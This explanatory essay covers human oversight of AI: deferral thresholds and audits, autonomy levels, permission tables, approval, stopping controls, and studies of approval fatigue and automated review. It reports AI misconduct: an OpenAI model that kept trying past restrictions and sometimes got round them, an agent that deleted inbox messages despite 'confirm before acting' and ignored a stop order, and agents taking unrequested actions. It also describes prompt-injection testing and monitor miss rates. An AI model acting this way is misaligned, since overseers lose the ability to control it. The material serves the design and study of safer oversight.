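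A threshold can also go wrong when the caseload changes. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran a Google system silently alongside normal screening at two London services in 2023, with a threshold based on data from 2016. The system flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. It still ranked cases as well as before, scoring a breast with cancer higher than one without about 98% of the time in both the older and newer data. Only the threshold was wrong, and the team had to raise it after about two weeks.

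In the benefits office, a similar change would make the share of claims going to people jump. Kelly and colleagues warn that such changes are hard to detect, because their figures varied greatly from week to week even without one. A provider can cause the same problem by updating its software. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the share of screen-detected cancers with the top score rose from 87.1% in one version of a model to 93.5% in a later one. An office that keeps its trial claims can run them through each new version before using it. Lång and colleagues planned to store the MASAI mammograms for this purpose.

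Errors that the AI is confident about are harder to find, because the rule never sends them to anyone. The same comparison of model versions found that only about 45% of interval cancers had received the top score in either version. Under the MASAI rule, the rest would have gone to a single reader. Some interval cancers leave no visible sign on the earlier mammogram, so not all of these were mistakes by the AI. But the newer version improved only on the cancers that radiologists were already finding, and not on interval cancers.

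Suppose a payroll company changes the layout of its payslips and the AI begins to read weekly pay as monthly pay. It grants the affected claims with 97% confidence. These claims may be only 1% of those decided automatically, so the overall calibration still looks acceptable. No one appeals against a grant, and caseworkers never see the payslips.

The caseworkers see only hard cases, so their recorded accuracy will fall even if their skill doesn't change. On the trial's figures, they would be right on about 76% of claims where the AI is 65% confident, compared with 82% overall. A manager who didn't know they were getting harder claims might conclude that they were getting worse. Their judgement may also change. The MASAI team showed radiologists the risk scores partly because it expected them to look harder for cancer in a high-risk group. A caseworker who knows that every claim she sees is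 doubtful might similarly become too ready to refuse.

### Random audits of automated cases

To find errors the AI made with high confidence, the office has to check some claims that its rule exempts from checking. It should choose them at random from all the claims the AI decided alone. Neither appeals nor a sample of the AI's least confident decisions would reveal the payslip fault.

If the AI decides 7,600 claims a month, including the 600 that reviewers had no time for, the office might audit 200 of them. At half an hour each, the audits take 100 hours, so reviewers can handle 2,200 referred claims rather than 2,400. The office stops reviewing the 200 claims where review would have saved least.

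The auditor should decide each claim without seeing the AI's answer, and ideally without knowing that the claim is part of an audit. The office can do this by mixing the audit claims into the ordinary queue before it issues the decisions, which also lets it correct mistakes before they reach anyone. This also gives caseworkers some routine claims to decide, which could replace the 100 ordinary claims a month that the office had set aside to maintain their skills.

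When the AI and a caseworker disagree, either may be wrong. If the AI is right on 95% of automated claims, the caseworkers are right on 82%, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 42 of the 200. The AI will be wrong in only about eight of these. A senior caseworker therefore has to settle the disagreements, and should also check some of the agreements, because the AI and the caseworker can make the same mistake.

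One month's audit gives only a rough estimate. If it finds ten errors in 200 claims, the true error rate could be from about 2% to 9%, while a year of audits at the same rate would narrow this to between 4% and 6%. The payslip fault affects 76 claims a month, so it would appear in the sample about twice on average, with a 13% chance of not appearing at all. The office should therefore look for the cause of each confirmed error as well as counting it. Two wrong grants would not stand out in a monthly total, but if both involve payslips from the same payroll company, the office has reason to send every claim with that company's payslip to a caseworker until the provider has fixed the fault.

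## Setting how far an AI agent may act without asking

A deferral rule suits the benefits office because each claim ends in one decision. The agent on a user's computer might take two hundred actions of different kinds to arrange one trip. A single confidence threshold for the whole trip would be too strict for opening a timetable and too lax for paying a hotel. The user, or the user's employer, therefore has to decide in advance which actions the agent may take without asking.

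### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang illustrate the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* with a single request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The agent has the same model, tools and computer at every level.

| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|---|
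| 1 | Operator | Suggests search terms, summarises a report on request, completes lines of code | The whole plan and every action |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then reads reports while the user analyses the data | Can edit the plan and the agent's work, and take over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the research, asking which topics to pursue and whether its references are reliable | Can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
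| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it needs a login, an access key or a yes to the report's format | Grants or refuses what the agent asks for |
| 5 | Observer | Chooses the questions, analyses the data and delivers a finished report | Can read the log and switch the agent off |

"Operator" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere, a user who does most of the planning.

Levels 3 and 4 are easy to confuse because the agent asks questions at both. A Level 3 agent might ask what the user needs from the report, while a Level 4 agent has already chosen a bulleted summary and asks only for confirmation. The user can refuse, but the agent has framed the choice, much as the AI summary framed the café worker's claim for her caseworker.

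Feng, McDonald and Zhang recommend Level 1 for high-stakes work that needs expertise, and Level 4 for jobs with many minor choices. Level 2 suits people who want to learn or keep a skill. The AI Agent Index (2025), a survey of 30 prominent agents, found products across the whole range, with chat agents at Levels 1 to 3 and agents that operate a web browser at Levels 4 to 5. Business agents are at Levels 1 to 2 while a customer is designing them and at Levels 3 to 5 once they are running. The index relied on public information and did no experimental testing, so these levels describe the products as documented.

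A home user who picks a browser agent may therefore be choosing Level 4 or 5 without knowing it. A single level for the whole agent is also too coarse, because the same user might be happy to be an observer while it renames photographs but want to be its operator when it handles money.

### Lessons from the driving scale

Carmakers have a similar scale. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard usually called J3016, has six levels, from no driving automation at Level 0 to full automation at Level 5. From Level 3 upwards the system does all the driving while engaged, but at Level 3 a person, the "fallback-ready user", must be ready to take over on request. The 2021 revision clarified this role, according to Assembly's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation*.

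A J3016 level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, not to the vehicle. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains that SAE avoids the term "autonomous vehicle" because it prefers to name the task that the system automates. Users would likewise learn much more from an agent's level if it named the task, as in "Level 4 for payments" rather than "a Level 4 agent".

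SAE also defines each level by the role the design gives the driver. A driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. Likewise, a person who clicks "yes" to an agent's requests without reading them still has the role of approver, so an agent's level is no evidence that anyone is overseeing it properly.

Other parts of the scale do not apply to agents. J3016 leaves out automatic emergency braking because a momentary intervention does not change the driver's role, but a momentary action by an agent, such as one payment or one email, can do most of the harm. A car in difficulty can usually slow down and pull over, whereas an agent that stops halfway through moving records from one database to another may leave both incomplete. Level 5 in a car means that the system can drive wherever a person could, but an agent can be at Level 5 for one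 trivial job, such as running calculations in the background.

### Setting permission by type of action

The user can settle permissions by asking five questions about each type of action:

1. **Can the user undo it?** If so, how completely, and for how long?
2. **How much harm could a plausible mistake do?**
3. **Whom does it affect?** A client has not agreed to put up with the agent's errors.
4. **Can anyone check the result?** A check before the action takes effect is worth more than one afterwards.
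5. **How fast could a person respond?** The answer matters only in comparison with how fast the harm would occur.

An agent can act alone and keep a log if the user can undo the action, little can go wrong and nobody else is affected. It should ask first if the action is permanent, could do serious harm or affects other people, provided the user has time to answer and can judge the request. If the user cannot judge it, as with a technical change to a database, asking for approval adds little protection. It is better to forbid the action or send the decision to someone who understands it.

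The need to act quickly can be a reason to let an agent act without asking. For essential services such as power grids, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, would let a system balance electrical load on its own, within safety limits built in by engineers, because people can't respond within milliseconds. They would require a person's approval for restoring service after a failure, where a mistake could cause major harm. An agent on a home computer that sees a stranger spending on the user's bank card should freeze the card and then tell the user, because waiting for an answer could be expensive and the user can unfreeze the card in a minute.

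Suppose that the user runs a small design business. The five questions might lead to these permissions:

| Action | Can the user undo it? | Possible harm | Who is affected | Can anyone check it? | Time for a person to respond | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | No, but reading changes nothing | Low, unless the agent passes the contents on | The user and anyone named in the file | Yes, from a log | Until the agent uses the contents | Act alone in the job's folder, ask elsewhere |
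| Editing a draft | Yes, from a saved version | Low | The user | Yes, by comparing versions | Until the user sends the draft | Act alone and keep the old version |
| Emailing a client | No | Medium, such as a wrong price | The client and the user | Yes, before it goes | None once it has gone | Ask before sending |
| Paying a bill | Sometimes, and slowly | High | The user and the payee | Yes, against the invoice | Usually days before the due date | Ask at first, later act alone for known payees under a limit |
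| Deleting records | Only from a backup | High | The user and clients | Poorly, since a missing record is hard to notice | Until the backup expires | Ask, with a list of records, and never delete permanently |

Changing the set-up can change the answers. If "delete" only moves records to a folder that keeps them for 30 days, the agent can safely do more alone. The user also has to define the types of action narrowly enough. Paying £40 to the usual electricity company and paying £4,000 to a new supplier are both "paying a bill", but they should have different permissions.

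Even narrowly defined types of action do not account for how actions combine. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, warn that operations that seem safe individually can combine in harmful ways. For example, the agent may read one client's contract, which the table allows, and then quote its prices in an email to a rival, which the user approves because the message looks routine. Permission to send messages should therefore depend on what the agent has read. After it opens a confidential file, it might have to name that file in any request to send a message outside the business.

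### What users do when they can choose

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how users set these permissions. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, asks before each action by default, but users can switch to automatic approval. Those with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Measured by turns, each lasting from when the agent starts work until it stops, the interruption rate rose from 5% among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

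Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. A headline in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* puts it less favourably, saying that experienced users don't intervene "much more often". Both readings fit the numbers, because even experienced users let about 91% of turns run without interrupting. Not every interruption catches a mistake. In a sample of 500,000, users supplied missing context or corrections in 32% and stopped an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%.

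Anthropic was measuring its own product, and its model Claude did much of the classifying. The company also concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action, which suits a company that sells agents. The conclusion may be right, but the study doesn't test it, because it doesn't compare the harm done in sessions with and without approval.

The experienced users are also an unusual group. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it long before reaching that number. Most of those who stayed were writing software, which they could test by running it. Anthropic notes that the shift may be slower where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

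The study is more directly useful on reversibility. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, Claude judged only 0.8% irreversible. At that rate, an agent that asked only before irreversible actions would ask two or three times in a job of 300 actions. The design business would probably get more questions, because nearly half of the sampled actions were software engineering, whereas its work includes sending emails, few of which can be recalled.

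### Raising autonomy on evidence

Users in Anthropic's study gave the agent more freedom as they became familiar with it. A record of checked results is a better reason. Suppose the agent has taken n independent actions of one type without a serious error. If its true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

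(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 payments without a serious error, the upper bound on the rate of serious errors is about 1%, so as many as one payment in a hundred could still go seriously wrong. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 error-free payments. A business that pays 20 bills a month would reach 300 in 15 months and 30,000 in 125 years.

The bound the user needs depends on what a mistake costs. If a wrong payment costs £500 on average and answering a request takes 50p worth of the user's time, asking is worthwhile if more than one payment in 1,000 would go wrong. The agent should therefore make about 3,000 clean payments before it stops asking. If a clumsy edit costs £5 to fix, the break-even rate is one in ten, and 30 clean edits are enough. These figures assume that the user would catch every error when asked. A user who would catch only half gains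 half as much from being asked, so the agent would need only 1,500 clean payments.

Independence is a hard condition to meet, since paying the same electricity bill 300 times amounts to roughly one test. A provider can pool 30,000 payments from thousands of users in a week, but a single software fault can affect all of those users at once, and their invoices may be very different from the design business's. If the user approved payments without reading them, there may also be errors that nobody has found. Before relying on a clean record, the user should compare a good share of the payments with the invoices and bank statements.

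The new permission should cover only the kinds and amounts of payment the agent has already made. If it has paid only known suppliers, and never more than £100, the user can let it pay known suppliers up to £100 without asking. One serious error among the 300 payments would raise the upper bound on the rate of serious errors from 1% to about 1.6%. The user should also find out what caused the error, because a fault that will recur matters more than the new percentage.

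### Lowering it again

A serious error is a reason to withdraw permission. So is a change to the model, the tools or the kind of work, because the agent's past record may no longer apply. An attempt to get round a limit should lower the agent's autonomy at once, even if it did no harm, because the user granted the other permissions on the assumption that the agent would keep to its limits.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, given to some of the company's staff, that could work on one problem for very long periods. Earlier models had stopped at a restriction and returned to the user, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way past. Some of its steps looked acceptable individually but led to results OpenAI would not have approved of. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this behaviour, so the company paused internal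 access.

Before restoring limited access under monitoring, OpenAI built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to keep to its instructions over long runs. It added a monitor that reviews the whole run, not just single actions, and can pause the work and alert the user. It also gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

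In July 2026 OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. This is the company's account of its own model, and it doesn't give the number of runs, so outsiders can't calculate an error bound. Still, OpenAI paused, found out why the tests missed the problem, and restored less than before, which is a good order for any deployer to copy. In the design business, an agent that had paid a fraudulent invoice would go back to asking about every payment, and its count of clean payments would restart at zero.

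### Should anyone build a fully autonomous agent?

Mitchell and colleagues would limit an agent's autonomy however good its track record. They argue that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. At the lower levels of their scale, developers control which code an agent can use and can block it from contacting outsiders, for example. An agent that writes its own code can create security breaches that nobody foresaw, and Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit that would justify this risk. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) also argues against full autonomy.

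Their evidence is a set of claims about agents, collected from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news articles. They grouped these claims under 14 values, such as privacy and safety, and reasoned about how greater autonomy would affect each value. For several, including efficiency and assistance to users, they found that benefits could grow along with risks. The claim that risk rises with autonomy is plausible, but they did not test it by running the same agent at different levels of autonomy.

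They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. This is a good argument against letting one system start a war. But it doesn't show that keeping a person involved is enough, because these people had independent warning systems to consult and enough time to do it. A person who saw only the faulty display would have been much less able to find the error.

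Feng, McDonald and Zhang cite this position and offer a partial reply. They distinguish autonomy from capability, so a better model need not lead to an agent that acts without asking. This counters the claim that full autonomy is inevitable, but it doesn't justify building fully autonomous agents, and if anything it makes a ban on them easier to obey. They also think the risks of Level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for agents in a closed environment, such as a simulation, and for work so complex that a user's intervention would make the result worse.

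Part of the disagreement is about definitions. The example agent in the five levels can run code at every level, but Mitchell and colleagues' scale describes any agent that creates and executes new code as fully autonomous. A Level 3 agent that writes an analysis program and consults its user throughout could therefore count as fully autonomous on their scale but not on the five-level one. A Level 5 agent still has an off-switch, which might satisfy Mitchell and colleagues' demand that people always keep "some level of control".

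OpenAI's account supports Mitchell and colleagues on whether "predefined constraints" hold once an agent is capable enough to test them. The designers had set limits, but a more persistent model got past some of them, so its capability reduced their control over its autonomy. Designers can choose capability and autonomy separately only while the agent cannot get past their limits. A ban is therefore reasonable for agents that can write and run code on live systems where a mistake could do grave and permanent harm. It would be excessive for an agent in a sealed simulation, provided that someone has tested the seal against that model, not just its predecessor.

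### Autonomy certificates

An employer that lets another company's agent into its systems cannot easily know how the agent behaves. Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose autonomy certificates, digital documents that set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. An outside government agency, nonprofit or company would run private tests and issue the certificate. Other developers and agents could read it, and any change to the agent's specification or environment would require a renewal.

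Feng, McDonald and Zhang suggest finding an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it does not reach a chosen success rate, a standby user helps a little more in each round until it does, and the least help that suffices determines the level. This mixes up capability and autonomy, which they want to keep separate. An agent designed to work without consulting its user could receive a lower level because it does poor work and fails the round without help. A certifier should instead record when the agent asks and whether it waits for the answer, both in tasks it fails and in tasks it completes.

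A certified level would also be a poor guide to danger. Feng, McDonald and Zhang point out that an agent that makes money alone carries similar risks to one that needs a single click of approval to do so. Frequent updates also make certification difficult in practice, because a new model or an added tool can invalidate the certificate, although Feng, McDonald and Zhang would allow faster renewal for minor changes.

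Certifiers would need much more information than developers now publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index (2026)*, which accompanies the survey of 30 agents, found that developers vary in transparency. It also reports that when the survey's compilers gave developers four weeks to correct their entries, only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. A certifier could make access a condition of the certificate, but it would still need about 30,000 independent runs without a breach to support a claim that an agent exceeds its level in fewer than one run in 10,000. It might have to start again after a major update.

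A more modest certificate could still be useful. It would name the version tested and list permissions by type of action, such as "pays known suppliers up to £100, asks before any other payment", with the number of trials and breaches for each. Before connecting the agent, an employer could compare that list with its own table of permissions and see whether a permission had been tested 300 times or 30,000.

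## Designing the controls: approval, interruption, reversal and stopping

The design business has decided which actions its agent may take alone and which it must ask about. It now needs controls that enforce those permissions and let the user step in when a permission turns out to be wrong. Article 14 of the AI Act will require an override and a safe stop for high-risk systems, but an agent on an office computer needs them too. The six main controls require different things of the user.

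| Control | What it does | What the person must know | Time it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance limit | Blocks a tool, folder, recipient or amount before the agent starts | Which jobs the agent will do, and the worst it could do with each tool | Minutes to set up, then occasional updates |
| Plan approval | Makes the agent set out its steps and wait | The goal, and what a sensible way to reach it looks like | A few minutes per job |
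| Action approval | Holds one action until the user allows or refuses it | What the action will really do, and whether the job calls for it | Seconds each, but perhaps dozens of times per job |
| Interruption | Pauses a running agent so that the user can correct it | What the agent is doing now, and what it should be doing | Less than the harm takes to happen |
| Reversal | Restores an earlier state | What changed, and whether anything has left the computer | Any time until the backup or refund period ends |
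| Safe stop | Ends the job with nothing half-done | Which step is in progress | A moment to trigger, longer to complete |

### Limits set in advance

A limit set in advance is the only one of these controls that needs nobody's attention while the agent works. The business might give its agent a payment card with a £300 monthly ceiling, access to one folder, and no ability to delete anything permanently. Something other than the agent should enforce the limit. A bank will decline a payment over the ceiling whatever the agent decides, whereas a written instruction to spend less than £300 works only if the agent follows it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but the agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

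People often avoid setting firm limits. Yan had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on the actions that an AI model passed to them. The third set a rule in advance (allow, ask or never) for each of four categories of action, such as spending money.

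The people who wrote rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided everything and 54% in the group with the AI model. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. For private data, "never" would have blocked every unrequested action without blocking anything useful, but 23 of the 35 people chose "ask". Some of the approvals may have been reasonable. For example, Yan counted a call to the airport to confirm the flight as unrequested, but most people were happy to allow it. Still, an "ask" rule does not limit the agent, so the design business should use "never" for actions it already knows it would refuse.

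### Approving a plan and approving an action

Suppose an agent proposes to pay the six invoices in a folder, archive them and email the accountant. The user can see at once that she paid one of them last week. She already knows what she wants done, which is most of what she needs to judge a plan.

To judge an action, the person approving it has to know its effects, which the prompt may not show. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a clean-up command that deletes temporary files in one project and source code in another, because it runs a file of instructions that differs between the projects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that prompts showing commands rather than their effects contributed to 31 of them. A useful prompt would read "delete 214 files, including 12 that you edited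 this week; you can restore them for 30 days".

A plan cannot cover what the agent discovers while working, and the agent may depart from it. The user therefore still needs to approve individual actions that are irreversible or fall outside the plan.

The agent also has to work out what a refusal covers. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They concluded that permission systems should separate refusing one action from refusing a whole approach. If the user rejects a payment because the amount is wrong, the agent should correct the amount. If she rejects it because she has stopped using that supplier, the agent should drop the other two payments to the same firm. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since they may reflect fatigue. After ten approvals for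 one supplier, the agent could suggest a standing rule and let the user decide.

### When the action outruns the person

An interruption works only if the user notices the problem, decides what to do and presses the button before the harm is done. Suppose an agent is emailing a new price list to 400 clients at five a second, and the prices are wrong. If the user takes 20 seconds to notice and 10 more to press pause, 150 clients will already have the wrong prices, even if the agent stops immediately.

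Slowing the agent down to one email every 10 seconds would limit the damage to about three clients, but the whole list would take over an hour. Sending the first ten emails and waiting for the user to look at one would be quicker. For actions that the user can undo, Yan suggests a short countdown, after which the agent goes ahead unless the user has cancelled.

People seem to use interruption mostly for slower problems. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who work with coding agents, 57% of whom watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% had intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A misunderstanding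 can take minutes to develop, but a deletion can finish before anyone reads about it in the output, so an advance limit or an approval is much better protection against deletion.

### Undoing what the agent did

Reversal lets users correct mistakes they did not foresee, but some actions are much easier to reverse than others. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) contrasts restarting a service, which another restart can often fix, with replacing the credentials that programs use to log in, which may lock out the people who would have to repair the damage. For the same reason, the design business should keep its backups in an account that the agent cannot change.

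Wu, Chen and colleagues built a system called Caper that makes reversal part of approval. It runs each command in a sealed workspace with no network connection and records what changes. A second AI model reads a short report of the effects and compares them with what the user asked for. Caper keeps the result if the model approves and otherwise restores the workspace to its earlier state. On tasks where the harm was hidden in a tool that the command ran, the same model blocked 62% of harmless commands without the report and 1% with it. The experiment did not include human reviewers, but they also cannot always tell from a command's text what it will do.

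The network has to be off because restoring files does not take back a message that has been sent. Another system in the same comparison let each command take effect and then showed the agent what had changed, so that it could undo mistakes. On one set of tasks, this left harm in 21.2% of tasks, compared with 19.7% with no approval at all, because the agent could not take back a password it had already sent.

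Users also have to know that an action happened before they can reverse it. Only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu, Wermke and colleagues logged or audited their agents' actions.

### Stopping without leaving a mess

Suppose the agent is paying a £1,200 printing bill. It sends the instruction, the bank transfers the money, and the agent marks the invoice as paid. If the user presses stop after the transfer but before the last step, the invoice still looks unpaid, and the business will pay it again the next time anyone works through the invoices.

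Stopping an agent partway through a data transfer can also cause problems. For example, an agent might be moving 5,000 client records to a new database and deleting each one from the old database as it goes. If the user stops it after 2,000, neither database will be complete. An employee who then uses the old database to tell clients about new bank details will miss 2,000 of them, and some of those clients may pay into a closed account.

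A designer can prevent both problems by changing the order of the agent's steps. The agent can mark the invoice "payment in progress" with a unique reference before it contacts the bank, and look for that reference on the bank statement before it tries again. It can copy all 5,000 records, check that the two databases match, and only then delete the originals. If someone stops the agent during the copying, the old database is still intact.

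When the user asks for a safe stop, the agent should start nothing new, finish or undo the step in progress, and report what it completed and what remains. This could take a minute, which is too long if the agent is sending confidential files to a stranger. The business also needs an emergency stop that immediately cuts off the agent's access to its tools, even if someone then has to sort out a half-finished job. The emergency stop must work even if the agent doesn't follow instructions. The researcher whose emails were being deleted needed a way to revoke the agent's access to her inbox, because telling it to stop did not work.

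### Where to put a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a point where the agent pauses until the user has looked at its work. If the user checks only at the end, one early mistake can spoil everything after it, but checking every step is tedious. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) treats the choice of when to check as a matter of saving time. In an experiment with 48 people, 81% preferred checkpoints during the task to a single one at the end, and tasks with these checkpoints took 13.54% less time.

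A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a check takes c seconds, each step goes wrong with probability p, and redoing a step takes t seconds. With a check every k steps, checking costs c/k seconds per step. A mistake will on average be about k/2 steps back when the user finds it, so redoing work costs about p × t × k/2 per step. The total is lowest when:

k = √(2c / (p × t))

If a check takes 20 seconds, 2% of steps go wrong and redoing a step takes 60 seconds, the user should check about every six steps. In a 30-step job, checking and redoing then add about 7 seconds per step, compared with 21 if she checks every step and 19 if she checks only at the end.

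The formula applies only to mistakes that she can fix by redoing the work. A step that nobody can undo needs a checkpoint immediately before it, however recently she last looked. Developers surveyed by Wu, Wermke and colleagues had similar preferences: 65% wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check when the instructions were ambiguous. The agent should pause over ambiguous instructions because a wrong guess at the start affects every later step.

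For the month's bills, the best time to ask for approval is after the agent has matched the invoices to suppliers and before it makes the first payment. The user can then judge all six payments from one list that shows the amounts and marks anything unusual.

### Approval fatigue and the August 2026 study

People who see many similar approval prompts tend to stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. When Anthropic published its February study of autonomy, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of its paid plans started in "auto mode", in which a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the evidence for the change.

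Users of Claude Code approved 97% of prompts about single actions but rejected 39% of plans. Anthropic infers that many people approve the prompts by reflex. This is plausible, but the two rates don't measure attention directly. Most actions are harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges, so a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. A user may also reject a plan because she wants a different design, even if she sees no danger in it.

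An experiment tested more directly whether people pay attention to approval prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic also ran the automated check on the same commands.

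| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, and about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate did not change with session length.

The table also shows that these testers would have added little to the check. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, so if either could block a command, the pair would have stopped 943, compared with 937 for the check alone. Putting an inattentive person behind an automated reviewer therefore does very little for safety.

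### Does the automated check beat a careful reviewer?

Anthropic was assessing its own product, and the result supports a change that also lets its agent run longer without interruption. The testers were not working on their own projects, and someone whose client files were at risk might have read the prompt more carefully. The experiment therefore shows that the check is much better than habitual clicking, but not that it is better than attentive review.

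Two findings suggest not expecting too much of human reviewers. Even early in a session, the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, so reducing the number of prompts may not be enough to make people read them. Developers also report being careless about prompts in their real work. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code still often approved at least one type of action without close review.

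Yan's participants did far better than Anthropic's testers, blocking 60% of the unrequested actions when they had to decide on every action. They saw only 18 prompts, each describing an action in plain language, and seven of those actions were unrequested. Anthropic's testers had to find a single dangerous prompt in a long session. How well people review therefore depends heavily on what they see and how often something is wrong. A fair test of attentive review would give people a few prompts that concern their own projects and state the effects explicitly.

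Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model classified 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode as involving serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. However, users chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems (the live systems customers depend on). If users follow that advice, manual sessions will include more of the work in which a mistake does serious damage.

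### Outside tests and criticism

Anthropic commissioned two outside tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the check in response, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in material it reads. None of its 720 attempts against three Claude models in auto mode succeeded. Those attempts covered 72 scenarios, each tried ten times. If repeats tend to turn out alike, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is closer to 4% than to 0.4%. Even without the check, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so most of the protection came from the models themselves.

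Researchers outside Anthropic have found weaker results on harder tasks. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an earlier version of auto mode tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. It let through 81% of the unsafe actions. More than a third of the actions that changed something were never checked, because the design exempts some types of action. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, and Ji and colleagues say their result does not contradict Anthropic's own figures.

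Wu, Chen and colleagues compared auto mode with Caper, inside Claude Code. When the harm was hidden in a tool that the command ran, 62.7% of tasks ended in harm with auto mode's check and 6.9% with Caper's. Caper is the researchers' own invention. They also used an OpenAI model as the automated reviewer in both cases, so the 62.7% figure doesn't describe the product that Anthropic sells, but it suggests that an automated reviewer has the same difficulty as a person when it is given only the text of a command.

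The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) accepts that approval fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts. But he notes that the check missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and he wants more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which means relying on limits set in advance.

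### Automated review for routine actions, people for exceptions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that lets actions on a list of safe types go ahead and checks the others. The check uses the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot argue for approval. If the check blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent has to ask the user. If no user is available, Claude Code ends the process. Anyone who leaves it running overnight should therefore arrange the work so that an abrupt end does no harm.

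*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how three of Anthropic's customers use auto mode. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, does all his coding in auto mode but reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' work before they go out. An engineer at Gusto, a software company, reviews each action by hand when the agent is working on production systems. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has set auto mode's check not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these cases, so they illustrate how satisfied customers divide the work but can't be used to estimate how often that division fails.

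The design business could do much the same. It would set firm limits on payments and deletion, approve the agent's plan, and leave file handling and drafting to the automated check. The user would decide on payments to new suppliers, emails to clients and anything that departs from the plan. She would have to consider those few decisions carefully. In the version of Yan's experiment that used an AI model, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to people, but they still approved 46% of them.

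### Decisions that move to the provider

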